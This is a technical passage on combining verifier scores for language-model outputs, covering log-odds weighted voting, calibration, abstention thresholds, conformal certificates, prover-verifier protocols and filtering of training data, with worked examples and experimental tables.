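Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Beyond Majority Voting* for a panel of different models, with each model's accuracy in place of the score. They prove that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes does better on average. When every voter is equally accurate, every vote has the same weight, so a plain majority is the best rule. This is the case when someone samples one generator repeatedly without a verifier. A verifier can improve on a plain majority only by giving different scores to different responses.

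### An example with two answers

Suppose the scores are calibrated, three responses give answer A with a score of 0.55 each, and one gives answer B with a score of 0.95. The log-odds are 0.20 for a score of 0.55 and 2.94 for a score of 0.95. With two candidates, log(m − 1) is zero, so the log-odds are the weights. The right half of the table applies the same rules after a distortion that raises 0.55 to 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.97.

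| Rule | A | B | Winner | A, distorted | B, distorted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes | 3 | 1 | A | 3 | 1 | A |
| Sum raw scores | 1.65 | 0.95 | A | 2.55 | 0.97 | A |
| Sum log-odds | 0.60 | 2.94 | B | 5.20 | 3.48 | A |
| Highest score | 0.55 | 0.95 | B | 0.85 | 0.97 | B |

If the scores are calibrated, B is the right choice. The log-odds totals differ by 2.34, which corresponds to a 91% chance that B is correct. Summing the raw scores leads to the wrong choice because it gives a score of 0.55 more than half the weight of a score of 0.95, although 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss between two answers.

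The distortion preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n still picks B. But the log-odds vote now picks A, and reading its totals as probabilities would give A an 85% chance when its real chance is 9%.

If a verifier doubles all its log-odds, both totals double and the winner stays the same. The distortion in the table, however, is harmful because it multiplies the weak log-odds by almost nine and the strong ones by only 1.2. A vote between two answers therefore needs log-odds that are right up to a common factor, which is a stronger requirement than correct order but a weaker one than full calibration. With more than two candidates, even doubling can change the result, because log(m − 1) doesn't double.

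Overconfidence is especially risky near the top of the scale because log-odds grow without limit as the score approaches 1. A single response scored 0.9999 has a weight of 9.2 and outvotes 45 responses scored 0.55. If the verifier gives such high scores too often, the vote becomes best-of-n. Capping scores at 0.999 limits the weight to 6.9.

### When responses share an error

The derivation assumes that, given the true answer, the responses are independent of one another and each score depends only on its own response. It also assumes that wrong responses are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Real generators often break these assumptions. In the problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, a generator that doesn't subtract the overlap gets 53 every time, and a verifier that misses this error once will probably miss it again.

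In the extreme case, the three responses for A repeat the same reasoning and the verifier makes the same judgement each time. Even if the scores of 0.85 and 0.97 are calibrated, the three responses then provide only as much evidence as one. A should have a weight of 1.73 and lose to B, which has 3.48, but the formula counts A's evidence three times and picks A.

A generator draws each sample separately, so its samples are independent once the problem is fixed. They are dependent for the voter, who doesn't know how often the generator is right on that problem. A generator that is right 70% of the time on average may be right only 30% of the time on a particular problem. If there are two candidates, the generator's part of the weight should then be log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, but a voter who uses the average will set it to +0.85. Drawing more samples then makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

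In multiple-choice tests, Ai and colleagues shuffle the options, which spreads a model's mistakes evenly over the letters. Shuffling doesn't remove the dependence between voters, because two models that favor the same wrong option will still both choose it, whichever letter it has.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across five sets of maths and science problems. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples from the same model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different families. Part of this correlation arises because some problems are harder for every model. Using models from different families reduces the correlation but leaves most of it.

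If all the voters agree on a wrong answer, weighting can't help, because there is no other candidate. Liu's panel of four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with up to ten options per question. On GPQA, this appeared to happen on six of 198 questions, but for two of them the panel's answer was correct and the grading software had rejected it. In one of the genuine cases, all four models attributed an absorption line to the usual hydrogen signal, while the reference answer was the cold interstellar medium.

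### Fitting the weights to real verifiers

Kuang and colleagues tested their weights on 35 pairs of models, matching each of five generators (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) with each of seven PRMs. They sampled 32 responses to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 112 responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. They fitted the weights on 1,000 labelled MATH problems or 100 labelled MATH500 problems, tested them on held-out problems, and repeated each experiment three times. All the voting methods used the same responses and scores.

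They fitted the weights in three ways. The one closest to the theory estimates f₁ and f₀ directly, by smoothing the scores of the labelled correct and wrong responses into two curves. For each new problem it also estimates q, as the average of the recalibrated scores of that problem's responses. The other two replace all of this with a single number b, chosen to give the most accurate votes on the labelled problems:

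log-odds weights: w(p) = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[b/(1 − b)],

linear weights: w(p) = p − b.

Adjusting b alone can correct for any verifier whose log-odds are off by a constant positive factor and a constant shift, as long as both are the same on every problem. Suppose the right weight is α times the verifier's log-odds plus β, with α positive. Dividing every weight by α doesn't change the winner, and it leaves the log-odds plus β/α, which is the log-odds rule with a suitable b.

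The table gives the accuracy on MATH with 32 responses, averaged over the five generators, for five of the PRMs. The last column uses the theoretical weights, fitted to each test problem using its labels. This is impossible in practice, but it indicates how much accuracy could still improve.

| PRM | Best-of-n | Majority | Raw scores | Smoothed curves | Linear | Log-odds | With test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
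| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

Plain majority voting does not use the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. It differs in the last row (59.2), probably because the responses or problems were different there. Comparing methods within a row is therefore safer than comparing PRMs across rows.

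Log-odds weights beat raw scores with every PRM in the table, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Most of the gain came from the two DeepSeek generators. With Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, log-odds weights raised their accuracy by 5.2 and 6.1 points, while the other three generators gained at most 0.6. Best-of-n sometimes beat the log-odds vote. With Skywork-PRM-1.5B, it reached 66.1% on the larger DeepSeek model, against 65.5% for the vote.

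The gains look larger when measured in computation, because accuracy rises slowly with the number of samples. Averaged over all 35 pairs, log-odds weights overtook ordinary weighted voting, which sums the raw scores, with about 37.1% of its computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. These figures exclude the work of fitting, which for MATH requires generating, scoring and labeling 32,000 responses per generator. That work is worthwhile only if the system then answers many more problems.

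The fitted weights were negative for low scores. Log-odds weights guarantee this, since any b between 0 and 1 gives negative weight to the scores below it. The linear rule is a better test because its b could take any value from −1 to 1, and a value of zero or less would have produced no negative weights. The best value was above zero for every generator. Negative weights stop bad responses from winning by repetition. With raw scores as weights, ten responses scored 0.1 sum to 1.0 and outvote one response scored 0.9. With log-odds weights and two candidates, the ten responses sum to −22.

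The smoothed curves did worse than either one-number rule, even though they follow the theory most closely. Kuang and colleagues found that the relation between score and correctness varies widely from problem to problem, so curves fitted to the whole dataset match few individual problems. Their estimates of q were also poor, with an average error above 0.2 for most PRMs. If q is really 0.5 and the estimate is 0.7, the weight of every vote rises by 0.85, about as much as if its score had risen from 0.5 to 0.7. Kuang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the right weights for each problem, but it generalised badly. The derivation requires calibration on each problem, which is much harder to achieve than calibration on average.

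The method also worked outside maths, though the gains were smaller. On questions from eleven subjects, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 responses per question, log-odds weights averaged 58.8% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for raw scores and 54.6% for a plain majority vote. They did better than raw scores in eight subjects and worse in three, but each subject had only about 100 test questions. When Kuang and colleagues fitted the weights on one subject and tested them on the others, the advantage over raw scores shrank to 0.6 points.

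### Why the best-calibrated score helped least

Taubenfeld and colleagues had each generator score its own responses instead of using a separate verifier. They tested nine models with between 2 and 123 billion parameters on four datasets covering maths, general knowledge and other kinds of reasoning. Their best score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to 1 when asked to rate its confidence in a response as 0 or 1. Voting with P(True) as the weight was as accurate with ten responses as a plain majority vote with 18.6 on average, so it needed 46% fewer responses. The true reduction is somewhat larger, because they counted a plain vote as needing 31 responses if it was still less accurate at 30.

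They compared P(True) with three other scores: a stated confidence of 0 or 1, a stated confidence from 0 to 100, and the average probability per token that the model gave to its own response. Both calibration measures are pooled over all questions, after each score is rescaled using one number chosen to make it as well calibrated as possible.

| Score | Saving at ten responses | Within-problem discrimination | ECE | Brier score |
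|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

The score with by far the lowest ECE helped the vote least. Good calibration didn't itself hurt, since P(True) had the second-lowest ECE and helped most. But ECE doesn't indicate which score to use. Within-problem discrimination measures how often a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one to the same problem, and it ranks all four scores in the order of how much they helped. Four scores are too few to establish a general rule.

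This is consistent with the derivation, in which a calibrated score gives the best possible weights for the information that the score contains. If a score is the same for every response to a problem, all the weights are equal and the best possible vote is usually a plain majority. The calibrated verifier that scores every answer 0.95 on easy problems and 0.05 on hard ones therefore gives a plain majority vote on easy problems. On a hard problem with two candidate answers, its log-odds are all negative, so the answer with fewer votes wins. That is the right choice when 95% of responses are wrong, but a rule with only positive weights can't produce it. Calibration pooled over problems guarantees even less, because errors on different problems can cancel.

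The other part of the explanation is that Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each response in proportion to exp(c/T) rather than to its raw score c. The temperature T controls how steeply the weight rises with the score, and they tuned it for each model and type of score on a tenth of the data. This tuning rescales the scores to suit the vote, so a score that discriminates well loses little from being badly scaled. In the two-answer example, B wins with the calibrated scores of 0.55 and 0.95 at any T below 0.36. After the distortion to 0.85 and 0.97, B still wins if T is below 0.11.

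Their results without tuning show how much the scale matters. In each row below, the scores rank the responses to a problem in the same order, and only the sizes of the weights differ. The figures are again savings at ten responses.

| Score | Raw score as weight | T = 1 | Tuned T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 32% | 30% | 46% |
| Response probability | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 20% | −1% | 30% |

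At T = 1, a ten-point lead on the 0–100 scale multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so the top-scoring response nearly always decides the vote. The same temperature is too high for P(True), because a response scored 0.9 counts only 1.5 times as much as one scored 0.5, and the vote stays close to a plain majority.

Two simpler rules help explain the 46% saving. Using P(True) only to break ties in a plain vote saved 28%. Returning the response with the highest P(True), a form of best-of-n, was much worse than voting: with ten responses, it was only as accurate as a plain majority vote over 5.4 responses. Best-of-n did better in Kuang and colleagues' experiments, where it beat a plain majority with four of the five PRMs in the table. The models, problems and numbers of samples differed, but a trained PRM may also discriminate better than a generator judging its own work.

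Exponential weights are always positive, so a poor response can't lower its answer's total as it can under the log-odds rule. Neither team tried the other's rule on its own data, and it is unclear how much negative weights help once the temperature is well tuned.

### Weighting voters by their accuracy

When the voters are different models, the simplest weight is each model's measured accuracy. Liu tried this and found no benefit. One model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, three models from other families each solved it once, and the candidate whose answer got the most votes from those three won. Weighting the three votes by accuracy gave identical results on two sets of AIME problems and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on four other benchmarks. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.8%, a difference of two questions. Liu concludes that an unweighted majority is the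 right rule.

The experiment was almost certain to give this result. When two of three voters agree, the third can overrule them only if its weight exceeds their combined weight. With raw accuracies as weights, that would require the models to differ greatly in accuracy, so in practice the weights could decide only cases where all three voters chose different candidates. The theory also calls for log-odds weights, which can differ much more than raw accuracies. On a question with four options, models with accuracies of 40%, 30% and 28% should have weights of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.15, so the best model should overrule the other two. With raw accuracies, it loses by 0.40 to 0.58. A fixed weight for each model also doesn't distinguish its good responses from its bad ones, as a verifier score is supposed to do.

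Liu's result shows that equal votes from different models are a strong baseline. On MATH-500, the panel chose a correct answer for 96.6% of problems, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% when each of four trained verifiers picked its highest-scoring answer from the same twelve candidates. On GPQA, the panel was correct for 35.9% of problems and the verifiers for 26.8% to 32.3%. But the panel needs three more full solutions per problem, and Liu used the trained verifiers only for best-of-n, not to weight votes.

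Weighting matters more in larger panels. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, studied panels of 38 to 174 models that judge which of two responses is better. In theory, if the judges err independently and their accuracies are known, dropping one never helps. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its log-odds weight is negative and reverses its vote. Accuracies measured on a few labelled examples are uncertain, so Li sets the weight to log[(c + 1)/(n − c + 1)] for a judge with c correct verdicts out of n. A judge with ten correct verdicts out of ten then gets a weight of 2.40 instead of an infinite one.

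In Li's experiments, dropping the weaker judges could still improve the accuracy of the vote. But after Li recalibrated the combined score, the full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. The gap was largest on RewardBench 2, with 174 judges. There, the average log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. Li attributes the full panel's advantage to weak judges' tendency to disagree with the others on difficult comparisons. Their votes help to show how far to trust the chosen winner, though they may do little to improve the choice itself.

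## Accepting answers above a threshold and abstaining below it

Best-of-n and voting always return an answer, even when every candidate is poor. A system that can abstain returns an answer only if its verifier score reaches a threshold, and otherwise leaves the question to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and selective error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

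An operator can calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is, or tune it on labelled answers. The calculation requires calibrated probabilities. Tuning works with uncalibrated scores, as long as a given score means the same thing on every problem and keeps that meaning after deployment.

### A threshold calculated from costs

Suppose accepting a correct answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining gives 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, accepting it gains p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average. This is positive when p is above 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. For a gain g and a loss l, the threshold is l/(g + l). If abstaining instead loses 0.5 because a person has to check each rejected answer, accepting is better whenever 5p − 4 exceeds −0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.7.

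Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. Accepting an answer breaks even when its probability of being correct is 0.8, but the operator sees only the verifier's score, so the system accepts answers scored 0.8 or higher. If answers scored 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, accepting them loses an average of 1 point each (0.6 − 1.6). Underconfidence also loses points, though this is harder to notice. If answers scored 0.7 are right 90% of the time, the system rejects them and forgoes an average of 0.5 points each.

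A verifier can rank answers correctly and still cause these losses. One that doubles the log-odds of a calibrated verifier ranks every answer the same way, but it gives 0.8 to answers that are right 67% of the time and 0.94 to those that are right 80% of the time. With the threshold at 0.8, the system accepts answers scored between 0.8 and 0.94 and loses up to 0.67 per answer. The right threshold on this verifier's scale is 0.94, which can't be calculated from the costs alone.

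The decision requires only that the score and the true frequency fall on the same side of 0.8, so the verifier doesn't have to be calibrated over the whole scale. Giving 0.99 to answers that are right 90% of the time does no harm here, but it would if the penalty for a wrong answer were 20, because the threshold would then be 0.95. A verifier therefore needs to be calibrated over a wider range if its users have different penalties for wrong answers than if the penalty is fixed.

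### A threshold tuned on labelled answers

An operator who has labelled answers can sort them by score, compute the selective error at each possible threshold, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error acceptable. This procedure doesn't require treating the scores as probabilities. For a score s, a threshold t and a strictly increasing function g, s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t). Applying g to both the scores and the threshold therefore changes neither the accepted answers nor the error-coverage curve, which gives the selective error at each level of coverage.

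In the ten-answer example, the badly calibrated ranker gives every answer a score between 0.90 and 0.99, but a threshold of 0.95 still accepts the five correct answers and rejects the five wrong ones.

The function g has to be the same for every problem. Subtracting 0.1 from the ranker's scores on only the easy problem doesn't change which answers best-of-n chooses. But it gives the five answers to the hard problem the five highest scores, and four of those answers are wrong.

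| Coverage | Selective error, original scores | Selective error, easy problem shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 70% | 29% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The two-value verifier gives every answer to a problem the same score, so it can't choose between answers in best-of-n, but it can help a system abstain on hard problems. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only the answers to the easy problem, which cuts the error from 50% to 20% at half coverage. Pooled AUROC is therefore more informative about abstention than within-problem discrimination is, even though it overrates such a verifier for selection.

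### Why preference training leaves each prompt's scores free to shift

Many systems use a reward model as the verifier. Developers often train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that a person preferred. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response y₁ to prompt x is preferred to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

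where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the sum of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)) over the pairs, where y₊ is the preferred response. Adding any amount c(x) to both rewards cancels in the difference and leaves the loss unchanged. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out, preference data therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. Those are exactly the shifts that can ruin a common threshold.

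*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single reward of this kind can't be read as a probability, and recommends adding a calibration layer before using it to accept or route answers. This helps when the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with abstaining. But a layer that applies the same increasing function to every reward can't remove shifts that differ between prompts, since it leaves the error-coverage curve unchanged.

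Although the preference loss allows any shift in a prompt's scores, a trained network always ends up with a particular one, which may carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of responses with the highest raw scores gave a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell for all six models. It fell by 0.07 to 0.15 points for the three trained on ratings and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three trained on preference pairs, whose shifts were evidently informative even though the loss had left them free.

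Redistributing the selected places among prompts, without changing the ranking within any prompt, could have raised the mean rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings after that would have added at most 0.055 points. Both estimates treat a single annotator's rating as the truth, so some of the apparent improvement is noise.

Training on ratings can determine how much a reward model's scores shift between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the mean rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between those ratings. In one control they left out the mean, and in another they swapped the means between prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on the correct means selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than the model trained without means, and 0.11 points higher than the one trained on swapped means. The model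 trained without means was slightly better than the one trained on correct means at ranking responses to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. Standard reward-model benchmarks test only rankings within a prompt, so someone who used one to compare these two models would have chosen the one that works less well with a common threshold. These results concern helpfulness, and shifts in scores for correctness could be larger or smaller.

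### Guarantees from a labelled calibration set

If 100 labelled answers show a 5% error rate above some threshold, the true rate may well be higher, especially if the operator tried many thresholds and picked the one that looked best. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies how strong a guarantee is possible when labels are scarce. A certificate here is a threshold chosen by a procedure that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, keeps the selective error at or below α. If the procedure finds no suitable threshold, it accepts nothing, which counts as meeting the target.

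1. Label one solution to each calibration problem and sort the solutions by score. Using several solutions to one problem would break the assumption that they are independent.
2. Fix up to 20 candidate sizes for the accepted set in advance, each of which corresponds to a threshold.
3. For each size, count the wrong solutions above the threshold. If the true selective error there is R, the count among m solutions follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability R. From this, compute an upper confidence limit on R that is too low with probability at most δ/20.
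4. Choose the largest accepted set whose limit is at most α. If there is none, accept nothing.

The third step divides δ by 20 because there are 20 thresholds to try. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/20, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

The best possible outcome for a threshold is that none of the m accepted solutions is wrong. If the true error were α, this would happen with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so a certificate requires (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/20, or

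m ≥ log(20/δ) / −log(1 − α).

For a target error rate of 10% at 90% confidence, this gives log 200 / −log 0.9 = 50.3, so the operator needs at least 51 accepted solutions with no errors. One error raises the requirement to 72. If 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong, half the target rate, the requirement is about 195. With a target of 5%, the operator needs 104 accepted solutions even if none are wrong. These figures count only accepted solutions, so if the verifier accepts half of the solutions it scores, the operator needs about twice as many labels.

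Balaji tested seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using about 37,000 graded solutions in all. The certificates were for GSM8K and used 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, about as many as an expert could grade by hand. The verifiers were simple classifiers trained on five kinds of signal, including the probabilities of the generated tokens and the model's internal activations.

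Qwen3-8B got about 9% of its solutions wrong, and certifying that same error rate required accepting at least 58 of the 74 calibration solutions with no errors among them. About seven of the 74 were wrong, and a verifier with an AUROC near 0.6 almost never ranked all of those in the bottom 16.

Accepting every answer meets any target error rate at or above the model's overall error rate, so only lower targets are informative. With the target at three quarters of the overall rate, 15 of 21 combinations of model and signal produced a certificate in no more than 10% of random draws of the calibration set. Mean coverage was 5%. The best combination, a classifier on the activations of Qwen3.5-4B, produced a certificate in 62% of draws and covered 39% of solutions on average. Across models, coverage followed the verifier's AUROC much more closely than it did the generator's accuracy.

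Another approach, conformal selection, ranks each new solution against the wrong solutions in the calibration set. If there are n₀ wrong solutions, a new solution that outscores all of them gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n₀ + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which controls the expected share of errors among the accepted solutions, compares each p-value with α times the share of solutions accepted. With 25 wrong calibration solutions and α = 0.10, it must accept either at least 1/(26 × 0.10), or 38.5%, of the test set or nothing. More accurate generators supply fewer wrong solutions, which raises this minimum. Qwen3-8B supplied six or seven on average, and the rule never accepted anything at the target tested.

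### How a valid certificate can usually be wrong

The guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ over all draws of the calibration set, including those where the procedure accepts nothing and so can't fail. But an operator acts only on the certificates the procedure issues. If it issues one with probability P, the chance that the true error exceeds the target when a certificate is issued can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 0.10 and P no more than 0.10, every certificate could be wrong. For example, a procedure that ignored the data and accepted everything 10% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the guarantee.

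Real test sets are too small to show whether a certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated normally distributed scores with a known error rate at every threshold. Each row below summarises 20,000 draws of the calibration set.

| AUROC | Overall error | Target | Calibration problems | Draws with a certificate | Certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 16% | 12% | 154 | 56% | 0.3% |
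| 0.71 | 16% | 12% | 154 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 0.71 | 16% | 8% | 154 | 0.5% | 52% |
| 0.76 | 22% | 11% | 78 | 0.4% | 69% |

When the target is nearly out of reach, the procedure produces a certificate only if the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors among the highest-scoring answers, which also makes the threshold look better than it is. The 69% is less alarming than it sounds, since it comes from only about 70 certificates in 20,000 draws. The misses were also small. In the median wrong certificate, the true error was 4–12% above the target in relative terms, for example 8.6% instead of 8%. It is therefore worth estimating how often the procedure is likely to produce a certificate before relying on one.

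Balaji also improved the procedure by removing the division of δ by 20. The new version sets its thresholds using the classifier's training data, before anyone looks at the calibration labels. It tests them from strict to loose, each at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies the last threshold that passed. Dividing δ is unnecessary because a wrong certificate requires passing the first threshold whose true error is above the target, which happens with probability at most δ. Starting with the strictest threshold would usually end the search immediately, because too few solutions score above it to pass any test. The procedure therefore starts at a threshold where the number of solutions is at or somewhat above the minimum needed to pass. For a single test at 10% error and 90% confidence, that minimum is 22 error-free solutions, compared with 51 when δ is divided by 20.

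With the target error rate set at three quarters of the overall error rate, the new procedure raised mean coverage from 5% to 16% and produced a certificate in 28% of draws instead of 10%. It covered more solutions in all 21 combinations. In the simulated setting where 52% of the standard certificates were wrong, about 18% of the new ones were wrong. But average coverage is still low, and more labels help only if the verifier discriminates well. In simulations with an overall error of 16% and a target of 12%, the system could accept half of all solutions with about 500 calibration problems if the verifier's AUROC was 0.76. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems weren't enough. All these guarantees assume that new solutions come from the same source as the calibration set, so they don't hold on a new benchmark or after best-of-n selection.

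### Abstaining on a weighted vote

The score can also describe a whole batch of responses. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, sampled 16 responses per question, took a weighted vote on the answer, and used the winning answer's share of the total weight as the score. The system returns the winning answer if its share is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The threshold comes from labelled questions, so a share of 0.8 doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of being correct.

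Their method, conformal risk control, limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. With n labelled questions, it picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next question as a wrong answer. With 200 labelled questions and α = 0.10, the threshold may accept at most 19 wrong answers. If the new question is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the questions is equally likely, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

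This needs far fewer labels than Balaji's certificates. In principle, nine are enough for a target of 10%. But the guarantee is weaker, because it holds on average over calibration sets rather than with 90% confidence for the set at hand, and it limits errors as a share of all questions rather than of the questions answered. In the first row below, the system answered 9.4% of all questions wrongly, which is within the 10% target, but it answered only 55% of them, and 16.8% of its answers were wrong.

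| Questions and generator | Weighted vote, always answering | Plain vote with abstention: accuracy (answered) | Weighted vote with abstention: accuracy (answered) | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems, Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 84.4% (50%) | 83.2% (55%) | 9.4% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.0% | 87.3% (71%) | 87.2% (75%) | 9.8% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87.4% | 89.6% (84%) | 90.1% (95%) | 9.4% |
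| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 89.9% (94%) | 89.0% (96%) | 10.7% |

The last column shows results for the weighted vote with abstention, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. The 10.7% figure is slightly over the target, which Gu and colleagues attribute to variation between splits. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from abstaining. Weighting the votes by a reward model's scores mainly let the system answer more questions at about the same accuracy, most clearly on GSM8K.

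Abstention improves accuracy only if correct winners of the vote clear the threshold more often than wrong ones. If a is the accuracy of the vote without abstention, and C and W are the fractions of correct and wrong winners that score above the threshold, then the accuracy of the answers given is aC/(aC + (1 − a)W), which is greater than a exactly when C > W. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, C and W were close and abstention helped little.

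Vote shares can also avoid the problem with preference-trained reward models. If each response has a weight of exp(q), where q is its reward, adding c to every reward for a question multiplies all the weights by exp(c). This factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total, so the shares stay the same. However, this also discards any useful information in the shift, such as a sign that all 16 responses are poor.

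### Verdicts from a prover and a verifier

A verifier can question the generator before deciding whether to accept its answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a protocol in which one model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 verifier turns. The system returns the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

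The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The system answered 77% of the questions, with 84.2% accuracy. On the questions where the system abstained, the prover was right 52.2% of the time. A stricter version, in which the verifier must challenge at least once, answered 65% with 89.9% accuracy.

Rules with different coverage are hard to compare by accuracy alone. The gain of 1 for a correct answer and loss of 4 for a wrong one, given at the start of the section, put the rules on one scale. The table applies these values to the results of Sedoc and colleagues, ignoring the computation used.

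| Rule | Answered | Accuracy when answering | Model calls | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of eight samples, always answer | 100% | 83.3% | 8 | 0.17 |
| Verifier accepts | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 | 0.16 |
| Verifier accepts after at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 | 0.32 |
| All eight samples agree | 72% | 91.5% | 8 | 0.41 |
| Eight samples agree and strict verifier accepts | 54% | 96.3% | about 14 | 0.44 |

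Requiring eight samples to agree beat both versions of the protocol in accuracy and in gain, though it needed more calls. The protocol does catch different mistakes, since the strict verifier rejected the answer on 8 of the 12 questions where all eight samples agreed on a wrong one. Combining the two rules gained little because the combination also rejected many correct answers. With only 198 questions, the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 is too small to draw a conclusion from.

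High accuracy on the accepted answers doesn't prove that a verifier is useful either. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and the smaller Flash-Lite as the verifier, 97.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but so were 90.7% of the rest. Under the scoring above, the rest are worth accepting too, because always answering would gain 0.72 per question, compared with 0.49 for following the verifier's verdicts.

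On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the answers that the Claude pair accepted were correct only 15.2% of the time, about seven points less than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Detecting such a reversal requires labels to compute the accuracy of both groups, although they describe it as a warning that needs no reference answers. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, separated the answers well, with 59.0% correct among those accepted and 31.0% among the rest. At a loss of 4 per wrong answer, the system should still have abstained on every question, since even the accepted answers were correct well under 80% of the time. A verdict alone isn't enough to determine this, because it doesn't include a probability to compare with 0.8.

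### Filtering training data

Developers also use thresholds to build training data from a model's own output. The model generates many solutions, the verifier scores them, and the developer trains on those above the threshold. Any wrong solution that scores above the threshold also becomes a training example.

The fraction of kept solutions that are wrong depends on the problem as well as the threshold. If a share p of the solutions to a problem is correct, and the threshold accepts a share T of the correct ones and F of the wrong ones, that fraction is (1 − p)F / (pT + (1 − p)F). The table compares a strict threshold (T = 0.90, F = 0.10) with a loose one (T = 0.98, F = 0.30).

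| Correct before filtering | Wrong after strict filter | Wrong after loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 31% | 55% |
| 5% | 68% | 85% |

The loose filter keeps slightly more correct solutions and three times as many wrong ones. On problems that the generator usually gets wrong, most of the solutions this filter keeps are wrong, and these are the problems where the generator has most to learn. Checking only the overall error rate can miss this. If half the solutions come from problems with p = 0.8 and half from problems with p = 0.2, the strict filter's data are 10% wrong overall but 31% wrong on the harder problems. The errors also tend to repeat, since a verifier usually overlooks the same mistake in every solution that contains it. Using a thresholded score as the reward in reinforcement learning rewards the same errors.

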